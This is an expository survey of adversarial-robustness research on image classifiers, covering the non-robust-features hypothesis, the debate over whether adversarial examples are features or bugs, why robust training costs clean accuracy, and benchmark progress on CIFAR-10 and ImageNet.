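When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 25.2% for random targets and 5.8% for fixed ones. With fixed targets, the new network gave the shifted answer 65.5% of the time, so it had learned from visible content. Not every small perturbation paired with a wrong label, then, teaches a network to classify. The networks trained on perturbations from the normal model also scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, so the result can't be explained by researchers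 tuning their methods to the usual test set for years.

Other studies have found the same effect. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Mouton and colleagues used random targets on medical images and got 59.24% on the pathology set, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays, where chance is 50%. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes a variant with no cat images in the training set. The network still recognised unaltered cats at test time. It had apparently learned what predicts "cat" from perturbed images of other things.

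The hypothesis also helps explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Networks trained on similar data may learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from that set.

### Leakage and the definition of a feature

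The online journal Distill published several comments on the paper in August 2019, along with replies from its authors. One comment argued that a network could still learn from robust features in the random-target experiment. Suppose a robust feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but a perturbation towards "cat" then adds 0.1 and one towards "dog" subtracts 0.1. This gives the feature a slight correlation with the new label, which a network could learn and use on ordinary images.

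Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with ten features from a robust linear model. A linear classifier that used only these features reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on the random-target images, and 6.81% after training on the fixed-target images. Leakage therefore accounts for some of the 63.3%, possibly more than Goh's simple features could detect. The 25.2% that Ilyas and colleagues got from a robust network's perturbations is also consistent with leakage. But leakage can't explain the fixed-target result, because the robust features in those images point to the wrong class. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this was a main reason for building the fixed-target set. Mouton and colleagues had no such safeguard, so leakage may have inflated their medical results.

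Goh's other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), is about the definition. For a linear feature with weights a, scaled to unit variance, the robust usefulness is

E[ y × f(x) ] − ε × ‖a‖\* / s

where s is the standard deviation of the feature before scaling and ‖a‖\* measures how far the attacker can move it per unit of budget. Goh applied this to telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, using the main directions in which the images vary. The directions that were easy to attack also predicted little on their own. Combining many of them produced a useful non-robust feature, much like averaging the weak features in the toy task.

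But Goh could also make a useful non-robust feature by mixing a useful robust feature with noise. Suppose r always equals the label, n is random noise with variance 1, and the attacker can shift n by 3 but can't change r. The feature (r + n)/√2 has a usefulness of about 0.71, which the attacker can lower to about −1.41. It meets the definition even though its only predictive part, r, is robust.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but argue that the experiment rules it out. An attack on such a feature changes only the noise, so a network trained on the fixed-target images would link r to the wrong class and fail on the ordinary test set. The real networks did well on that test set. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the definition alone suggests. Both sides consider finding a more precise definition an open problem.

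Eric Wallace suggested that the new networks might simply be copying the original one, since any model's labels carry information about how it classifies. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the new networks can't be copying weights, because the effect appears across architectures. The networks may be copying features, but the hypothesis predicts this, and copied features would give good test accuracy only if they predicted the labels of new images.

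### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that features that generalise do not explain every adversarial example. Readers could easily conclude otherwise from the original paper, which describes adversarial vulnerability as a "direct result" of sensitivity to such features.

Nakkiran trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 and searched for perturbations that fooled the target network but left the other ten correct. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a standard attack succeeded 99.6% of the time and produced the same wrong answer in a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran's attack succeeded 98.6% of the time but transferred to the new network only 0.8% of the time. In the fixed-target experiment, a network trained on images from the standard attack reached 23.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set, while one trained on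 Nakkiran's images reached 2.5%. The second network had learned from the visible content instead, and gave the shifted answer 75.9% of the time.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile predictive pattern. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can tell black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by almost 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But a network trained to fit 99.9% of its 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. The cause was overfitting, because the network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data.

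Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that they had allowed for other causes in a footnote to the original paper. They argue that removing bugs won't remove the vulnerability as long as networks also rely on useful non-robust features. They add that Nakkiran's examples support the link between features and transfer, because networks learn nothing useful from the examples that don't transfer.

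Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is. For each successful attack on a network, they ran the original and altered images through four more networks that differed from it only in their random starting weights. They treated the example as a bug in the attacked network if the four networks' outputs hardly changed. They concluded that the attack had altered features of the data if the outputs changed about as much as they would between real images of the two classes. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that changed the outputs by less than a tenth of that difference, which makes them likely bugs. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that keeps the loss low when the network's weights change slightly.

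| Attack budget (ℓ∞) | Likely bugs, ordinary training | Likely bugs, sharpness-aware minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, almost all the examples a standard attack found involved features that several networks shared, but at 1/255 most did not. These figures describe only the examples that one kind of search tends to find. Nakkiran looked specifically for bugs, the examples that don't involve shared features, and found them almost every time at 8/255, so they are common at that budget too. Sorting examples this way also assumes that networks trained from different random starts learn the same features, and Crawford and colleagues expect many examples to fall between the two kinds.

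Sharpness-aware minimisation is a good test of Engstrom and colleagues' reply, because it reduced the share of likely bugs without making the features more robust. The average change per pixel needed to alter the features was 0.013 after both sharpness-aware and ordinary training, and 0.051 after adversarial training. With sharpness-aware minimisation, the network's robust accuracy was still only 0.6% at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

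There is strong evidence that standard image datasets contain useful non-robust features, that ordinary networks learn them, and that they are enough to classify new images with accuracy well above chance. These features do not, however, explain all adversarial examples.

### Effects on accuracy and distribution shift

Some critics saw the hypothesis as a special case of a familiar problem, in which models learn superficial correlations and fail when those correlations change. They argued that an adversarial attack is just the worst case of distribution shift and that small perturbations get too much attention. Engstrom and colleagues agree that researchers should study a wider range of changes. They also point out that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would remove, rather than as a result of learning something useful.

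The results of Mouton and colleagues support the critics, at least for artificial corruptions. When networks were trained only on non-robust features, their accuracy on corrupted images usually fell to slightly above chance. On OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 82.90% to 72.60% but raised accuracy on corrupted images from 27.72% to 60.90%.

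Non-robust features may sometimes mislead a network even on unaltered images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a normally trained ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet images. The normal network alone was right on 10.00% of the images, and the robust network alone on 4.28%. They attribute the normal network's errors on that 4.28% to non-robust patterns that point to the wrong class. When they filtered out fine detail, the normal network got 31.8% of those images right. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had selected images that the network got wrong, so no change to the images could lower its accuracy on them. Cropping 2% from the edges also removed about a third of the images from this group, but a similar number of new ones entered it.

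A task can have useful non-robust features without forcing a choice between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues give an example with two features where ordinary training relies partly on the non-robust one, although a classifier that ignores it would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Adversarial training finds that classifier. In the normally distributed classes they analyse, however, robust training reduces accuracy. Whether dropping non-robust features must reduce accuracy depends on how well the robust features can predict without them.

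### Do the features help under other training objectives?

A pattern might help a network trained on labels but be of little use for anything else. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this with three training methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise. Li and colleagues applied each method to robust and non-robust image sets, which they built from networks trained on labels, using Ilyas and colleagues' method. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to the resulting network's internal activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same training method achieved with natural images.

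Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, rather than real features. On CIFAR-10, the robust images scored at least 0.79 under every method, while the non-robust images scored 0.43 under contrastive learning and 0.31 under the least favourable method. On Tiny ImageNet, the robust images scored 0.88 with labels and 0.86 with diffusion training, while the non-robust images scored 0.65 and 0.14. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained on labels but poorly between training methods.

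This result narrows the original claim but doesn't refute it. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label, and the non-robust images still met that definition. Training without labels does little to make a model retain a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting them. But the result does make it harder to argue that networks have discovered something important about dogs or ships that people overlook.

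Li and colleagues also questioned how much robustness classifiers gain from the robust training set. A classifier trained normally on that set had 18.93% accuracy under a stronger set of attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. But under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy was only 3.52% when training used labels and 0.23% when it used contrastive learning. Li and colleagues suggest that robust features in the data aren't enough to make a model robust and that the model itself must also change.

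Crawford and colleagues offer a different explanation. Their network trained on robust images had 2.0% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained one, but under a tenth of the successful attacks on it were likely bugs. Most exploited non-robust features, so these features had either survived the filtering or reappeared in training. A dataset doesn't fully determine which patterns a network will use, and a robust feature may be made up of many fragile ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) similarly reports that a classifier trained on data where only non-robust features were useful scored well above chance on test data where only robust features were useful. If the two kinds overlap this much, filtering images can't cleanly separate them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests that the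 cause is instead the way networks store features in superposition. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training may reduce superposition by discarding non-robust features.

### Can an explanation be both meaningful and faithful?

Ilyas and colleagues also argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, its explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A faithful explanation has to include every pattern the answer depends on, even one that looks like noise. A method that makes input gradients look cleaner may therefore hide part of what the model used. To get explanations that are both faithful and meaningful, developers have to train the model differently so that it relies on different features.

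The argument is sound if the patterns are meaningless to people, but the experiments don't establish that. They measure accuracy, and the formal definition of a non-robust feature doesn't mention people. A pattern can be easy to disrupt and still be recognisable to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that perturbations from ordinary attacks contain features people can identify. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* suggests that non-robust features may be more interpretable than the perturbations make them appear, because they rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people guessed networks' labels for many nonsense images at rates well above chance.

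The conclusion also depends on what counts as meaningful. It is most convincing for explanations that people should understand at a glance, such as a highlighted photograph. It is weaker for mechanistic interpretability, where researchers may come to understand an unfamiliar computation by studying it, as they did with the network that used Fourier transforms for modular addition. An explanation can also be partly meaningful if, for example, it attributes most of a decision to the shape of an animal's ears and the rest to a fine texture with no everyday name. A doctor or an engineer could still learn from such an explanation how much to trust the answer.

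The philosopher Buckner asks whether such a texture is a real property of the objects or an artifact of how the network processes images. Lens flare, for example, is an artifact of the camera, but it can help predict where the sun is. The poor results under other training methods give some reason to suspect artifacts. If the model does rely on an artifact, a faithful explanation that revealed this would be valuable even if it looked like noise, because it would give the developer a reason to retrain the model.

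## Why does robust training cost accuracy when a robust and accurate classifier exists?

Yang and colleagues argue that the classes in image datasets are separated well enough for some classifier to be both accurate and robust. Yet adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy. Researchers have blamed too little data, networks that are too small, classifiers that are too simple, and training methods that generalise poorly.

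### Too little data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task that takes one labelled example to learn and many more to learn robustly. The label y is +1 or −1. Each of the d features follows a normal distribution with mean yθᵢ and standard deviation σ, and the learner doesn't know the θᵢ. A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average of the results as its weights.

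Suppose there are a million features, each θᵢ is +1 or −1, σ is 15, and the attacker can change each feature by 0.25. The learner then does as follows.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 0% |
| 10 | about 100% | about 67% |
| 20 | about 100% | about 100% |

With one training example, each weight is the true +1 or −1 plus noise of typical size 15. On an ordinary input, the effects of this noise largely cancel out, but an attacker can make them add up. Averaging 20 examples cuts the noise in each weight to about 3.4, which makes the true signal strong enough for the classifier to resist the attack.

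For σ proportional to d^¼ and ε up to a small constant, Schmidt and colleagues bound the number of examples n that robust learning takes:

c / log d ≤ n / (ε²√d) ≤ c′

Here c and c′ are constants. At a fixed ε, the amount of data needed for robust accuracy therefore grows roughly as √d, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy. The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm. Too few examples provide so little information about the θᵢ that the learner can't distinguish the two classes after a single shift within the budget, and its robust error is close to 50%.

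The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends heavily on the task. In a second task, every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value back to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images a network needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

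These results explain low robust accuracy better than they explain lost clean accuracy. In the first task, the same weights are best for both goals, so aiming for robustness does not lower clean accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) describes a task where a shortage of data would lower both robust and clean accuracy. For 50,000 training examples, the task has 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of the 4.2 million combinations. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number.

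A classifier that uses the last feature is always right unless it is attacked, and one that applies the whole rule is always right even then. But 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the combinations, and a learner can only guess the rest, so its average robust accuracy is below 51%. If training makes it ignore the last feature, its clean accuracy falls to about the same level.

CIFAR-10 resembles this task to some extent. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy on what remained, using patterns so faint that a small perturbation can overwrite them. On only the 16 directions with the most variation, which hold about 72% of the total, an ordinary network reached about 43%. So robust training has to give up some of the patterns that generalise most easily. Doubling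 the training data added about five points of certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which a proof rules out any successful attack within the budget.

### Correct labels that make predictions worse

Training on altered inputs can raise error on unaltered inputs even if every label is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of three features.

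Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 2) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with target 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and training returns the one with the smallest sum of squares, (0, 0, 2). Now add the example (1, 1, 0), which stands in for a perturbed input, with its correct target of 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 2). Adding the example moves the first weight closer to its true value but moves the second further from its own. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first two have variances of 1 and 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

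In general, let the first two true weights be a and b, with a positive sum, and let the variances be v₁ and v₂. The extra example raises clean error exactly when

v₂(a − 3b) > v₁(3a − b)

The learner selects small weights regardless of how much each feature varies, so it leaves an error in the weight of the feature where errors reduce accuracy most. This loss of accuracy disappears if all the features vary equally, or if there are enough examples to determine every weight.

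On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the number of labelled images grew. Tsipras and colleagues had seen the opposite trend on handwritten digits, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few images but reduced it when there were more. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theoretical study by Min and co-authors in which both trends occur. Under a weak attack, the gap first grows with the amount of data and then disappears, while under a strong attack it remains even with infinite data.

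Unlabelled data can reduce the cost through a method called robust self-training:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model robustly on both sets.

The learner can use unlabelled inputs to estimate how much each feature varies. In the example above, it can now choose weights that fit both training points and keep its predictions on typical inputs close to the ordinary model's. The resulting weights are (10/11, 1/11, 2), and the error falls to 0.09. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the method never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

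They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

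With the extra images, adversarial training was 4.6 points less accurate than ordinary training on the same images, down from 7.9 points without them. In the theorem, the extra images remove this gap. At smaller budgets, robust self-training had a lower clean error than ordinary training on the labelled images alone.

### Networks that are too small

A robust classifier's output can't change much when its input changes slightly. One measure of this is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower limit on it for any model that fits noisy training labels so closely that it has memorised some of the noise. With n examples, d dimensions and p parameters, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

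Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd / p)

The simplest case has random labels of +1 and −1. When the input dimension d is large, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it rarely matches both labels. A single function with Lipschitz constant L has a chance of at most about exp(−nd/L²) of fitting all n labels. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting. For constant L, this is about nd parameters, compared with about n to memorise the labels without requiring smoothness.

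For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 150 million. The limit on the Lipschitz constant would be about four times as high for a model with 10 million parameters as for one with 150 million.

These figures use the number of pixel values as the dimension, which is probably far too high. Neighbouring pixels are closely related, so photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly over 10 effective dimensions for MNIST, which has 784 pixels, and about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 also had 40, the law would require only 2 million parameters.

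The dimension assumed for the data can change whether existing networks seem too small to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke took ImageNet's effective dimension to be about a hundredth of its roughly 200,000 pixel values, or 2,000. They calculated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, but robustly trained networks had at most about a billion. With 40 dimensions and their figure of 14 million images, the requirement falls to 560 million parameters, fewer than the largest of those networks had. The true figure may lie in between, because under the law, data confined to a small region behaves as if it had more dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative.

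The law also assumes that smooth functions of the input stay close to their average, as they do for normal distributions and several others. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves versions with weaker assumptions, including one for examples that depend on earlier ones. Peter also reports von Berg and co-authors' version for classifiers, which limits the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead of the Lipschitz constant.

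A large enough network isn't necessarily robust, though. Peter cites work by Bombari and co-authors showing that a simple kind of network, with random and fixed first-layer weights, stays non-robust at every size. Size also doesn't seem to be the main obstacle on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert trained networks that fitted nearly the whole training set with certified robustness, but they still did much worse on test images. Prach and Lampert expect larger datasets to need larger networks, as the law also implies. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) likewise concludes that more data can make a smooth fit harder, without using Bubeck and Sellke's assumption about the distribution.

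The law's conclusion also doesn't apply if a developer stops training before the network starts to fit noise. Size can still affect clean accuracy, however. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) reports that the clean error of adversarially trained networks fell as their size increased.

### Classifiers that are too simple

A classifier can be too simple to be robust even if there is no noise to memorise. Suppose an input has two features that are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is their product. A third feature equals 0.05 times the label, and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1. A linear classifier that uses only the third feature is 100% accurate on clean inputs and always wrong under attack. No linear classifier does better than 75% under attack, and one that reaches 75% is also only 75% accurate on clean inputs. A classifier that multiplies the signs of the first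 two features is 100% accurate both on clean inputs and under attack.

Anyone who tested only linear classifiers on this task would find a trade-off. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, suggests that something similar may happen with real networks, and constructs tasks where a robust classifier must be more complex than an accurate one, in some cases exponentially so. In one of them, according to Morris and colleagues, every linear classifier satisfies

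robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive γ. If γ were ½, a linear classifier with 1% clean error would have at least 90% robust error.

Ordinary training may favour classifiers that are too simple, even in networks that could represent better ones. In a small two-class experiment, *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found that three networks of different sizes all learned boundaries too simple to be robust. Classifying each point by its nearest training example was much more robust.

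At the opposite extreme, a classifier can divide the space in any way at all. Morris and colleagues proved that robustness then moves the decision boundary by at most order √ε, or order ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth. Their proof is by contradiction. If the best robust classifier's region for one class extended much further than this into territory where the other class is more likely, cutting a ball out of the region there would lower the robust error, so the classifier couldn't have been the best one.

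The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, not just linear ones as Morris and colleagues describe it, so a more complex classifier would not help in the task it analyzes. It is compatible with the 2026 theorem, which requires the probability of each class to vary continuously across the input space. The older task doesn't meet that condition because its strong feature takes only two values.

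Full flexibility also takes a great deal of data. For a classifier trained on a finite sample, the guarantee of Morris and colleagues requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, where d is the number of dimensions and C is between 1.5 and 3. With 30 dimensions and an ε of 0.031, that is at least about 10⁶⁸ examples. Real tasks may need far fewer than the proof assumes, but Prach and Lampert's task shows that exponential growth in the number of dimensions is sometimes unavoidable. A developer who moves to more flexible classifiers to get enough complexity may therefore lack the data to train them.

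### Training methods that generalise poorly

On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the accuracy lost to robust training is lost on new images. Yang and colleagues trained one network normally and another adversarially. The normally trained network correctly classified 100.00% of unaltered training images and 93.81% of unaltered test images, compared with 99.84% and 83.51% for the adversarially trained network. Accuracy was therefore only 0.16 points lower on training images but 10.3 points lower on test images. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy also fell from about 93% on training images to 43.51% on test images. Optimisation had found weights that fitted the training data robustly but generalised badly.

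Long training can make this worse. Rice and colleagues (2020) found that after a certain point in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images starts to fall. They called this robust overfitting, and stopping early worked best as a remedy. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, traced robust overfitting to particular training images. They ranked images by how often the network classified them correctly under attack during training. Many of the lowest-ranked images look ambiguous to people. When Dong and colleagues removed about the lowest 30% from CIFAR-10, robust overfitting disappeared under standard adversarial training, but it often remained prominent when they removed images at random.

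This fits Bubeck and Sellke's account if ambiguous images act like noisy labels, which a network can fit only by becoming less smooth. It also complicates the advice to collect more data, since removing up to 40% of the images in this order lowered robust accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Removing the difficult images also shrank the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training. This is weaker evidence that the trade-off itself had eased, because part of the gap may have closed through the ordinary model getting worse. Ordinary training benefits from difficult images, and it reached higher clean accuracy when trained on the difficult, low-ranked half of CIFAR-10 than on the high-ranked half.

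Better regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training data, helps on some datasets more than others. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, a version of robust self-training that used only labelled images reached 95.19% clean accuracy and 55.22% robust accuracy with dropout. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.66% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of one version of TRADES from 85.55% to 86.43% and its robust accuracy from 46.63% to 49.01%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 93.87% clean accuracy, so most of the gap in clean accuracy remained.

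Standard adversarial training may give up more accuracy than its robustness requires, even with the same data and network. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, identified training images that a network classified correctly but that an attack a tenth of the usual size could cause it to misclassify. Weakening the training perturbations on these images hardly affected the final robust accuracy, and at a suitable strength it improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images greatly reduced robustness. They conclude that full-strength perturbations of images near the decision boundary mostly make the boundary more complicated, without teaching the network anything that carries over to new images.

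## How much accuracy does robustness cost in practice?

On the standard image benchmarks, the best adversarially trained networks have become more accurate on both unaltered and attacked images since 2018, but they are still less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary networks. The size of the gap depends on the strength of the attack and the ordinary network used for comparison. Robustness to ordinary changes in data, such as blur or unfamiliar settings, follows a different pattern.

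### Benchmark scores since 2018

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced it, the main test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some with access to the network's internals and some without. Because every network is tested with the same attacks, scores from different years are comparable. Four of the published defences on the CIFAR-10 list turned out to have less than 2% robust accuracy. AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, so the leaderboard gives a second, lower figure where a stronger attack is known. For example, the 2024 method MeanSparse scored 75.28% against AutoAttack but 73.10% against an attack designed specifically for that method.

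The table gives the lowest known robust accuracy of some leading CIFAR-10 networks, as listed in April 2026, for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. WideResNets are standard image networks, and the numbers in their names give their depth and width.

| Year | Network and training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
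| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues' method | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Yes | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

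Most of the progress since 2020 has come with more training images. The two 2020 networks come from the same paper and have the same architecture, but the one trained on extra images was 5.8 points more accurate on clean images and 8.7 points more accurate under attack. Among networks trained without extra or synthetic images, the best robust accuracy rose only from 57.14% in 2020 to 58.09% in 2024. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' theorem that robust learning can take far more data than ordinary learning.

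No network on the list is newer than 2024. Researchers may have moved on to other problems rather than reached a limit.

ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test models on it with a smaller budget of 4/255. The scores below are all for AutoAttack. The 2022 scores come from *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) and *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), and the 2024 score comes from Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026). The scores marked 2026 come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which used a sample of 1,000 images. ViT and Swin are types of transformer, and B and L stand for base and large.

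| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ViT-B, 10 passes through the data | 62.34% | 28.81% |
| 2022 | Swin-B | 75.05% | 47.42% |
| 2024 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| 2026 | ViT-B, 300 passes through the data | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| 2026 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The two ViT-B networks are about the same size, but the later one, which was trained for longer and with stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images), scored 12 points higher on clean accuracy and 21 points higher on robust accuracy. The earlier network was therefore far from the Pareto frontier. Extra data played little part on ImageNet, since 29 of the 30 networks on that leaderboard used none.

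### The gap to ordinary networks

Papers on robust training rarely report the accuracy of an ordinary network on the same task. Bunzel made that comparison for 186 networks on RobustBench. The table shows how many points of clean accuracy robust networks lose relative to two kinds of reference. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Test and attack budget | Ten most robust networks, against the best ordinary network | All robust networks, against ordinary ones of the same or similar design |
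|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 13.1 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 21.2 | 17.5 |

Neither column isolates the effect of adversarial training. The best ordinary ImageNet network, at 91.0%, is CoCa, a large model trained on images and text, so much of the 13-point gap may come from its size and data. The second column probably understates the loss of accuracy. About half of its comparisons use an ordinary network of a related design, sometimes a much smaller one, because no ordinary score was available for the exact design. WideResNet-70-16, for instance, is compared with an ordinary WideResNet-40-8. Bunzel also took some of the ImageNet reference scores from an old training recipe instead of an improved one.

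A more direct comparison trains the same network with ordinary training and with adversarial training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* did this with three sizes of a transformer called XCiT. With ordinary training, they reached 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65% accuracy on ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered this by about 10 points, which is a fair estimate of the drop for networks of this kind in 2022. Later recipes have probably reduced the drop, but it is uncertain by how much, since better recipes also help ordinary networks.

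### Scaling and the limit near 90%

If more data and larger networks raise robust accuracy, enough of both might solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and trained the last network in the CIFAR-10 table above. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted a formula to the results:

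loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

The formula implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of its training data. With the same computing budget, a network with 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger one.

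The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people also score near 90%. They predict that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extends the trend by a factor of hundreds of millions.

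The predicted limit depends partly on the choice of formula. A simpler power law, with no E term, also fitted the training runs. For one set of synthetic images, it predicted a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the minimum of 0.56 implied by the formula with an E term. Under both formulas, progress from scaling alone is slow, but the fits don't show whether it eventually stops.

The human study is separate evidence for a limit. The best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images after AutoAttack had altered them. Three members of the research team labelled those 2,629 altered images and were right about 64% of the time. If people would also label the other 7,371 correctly, as the network did, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%.

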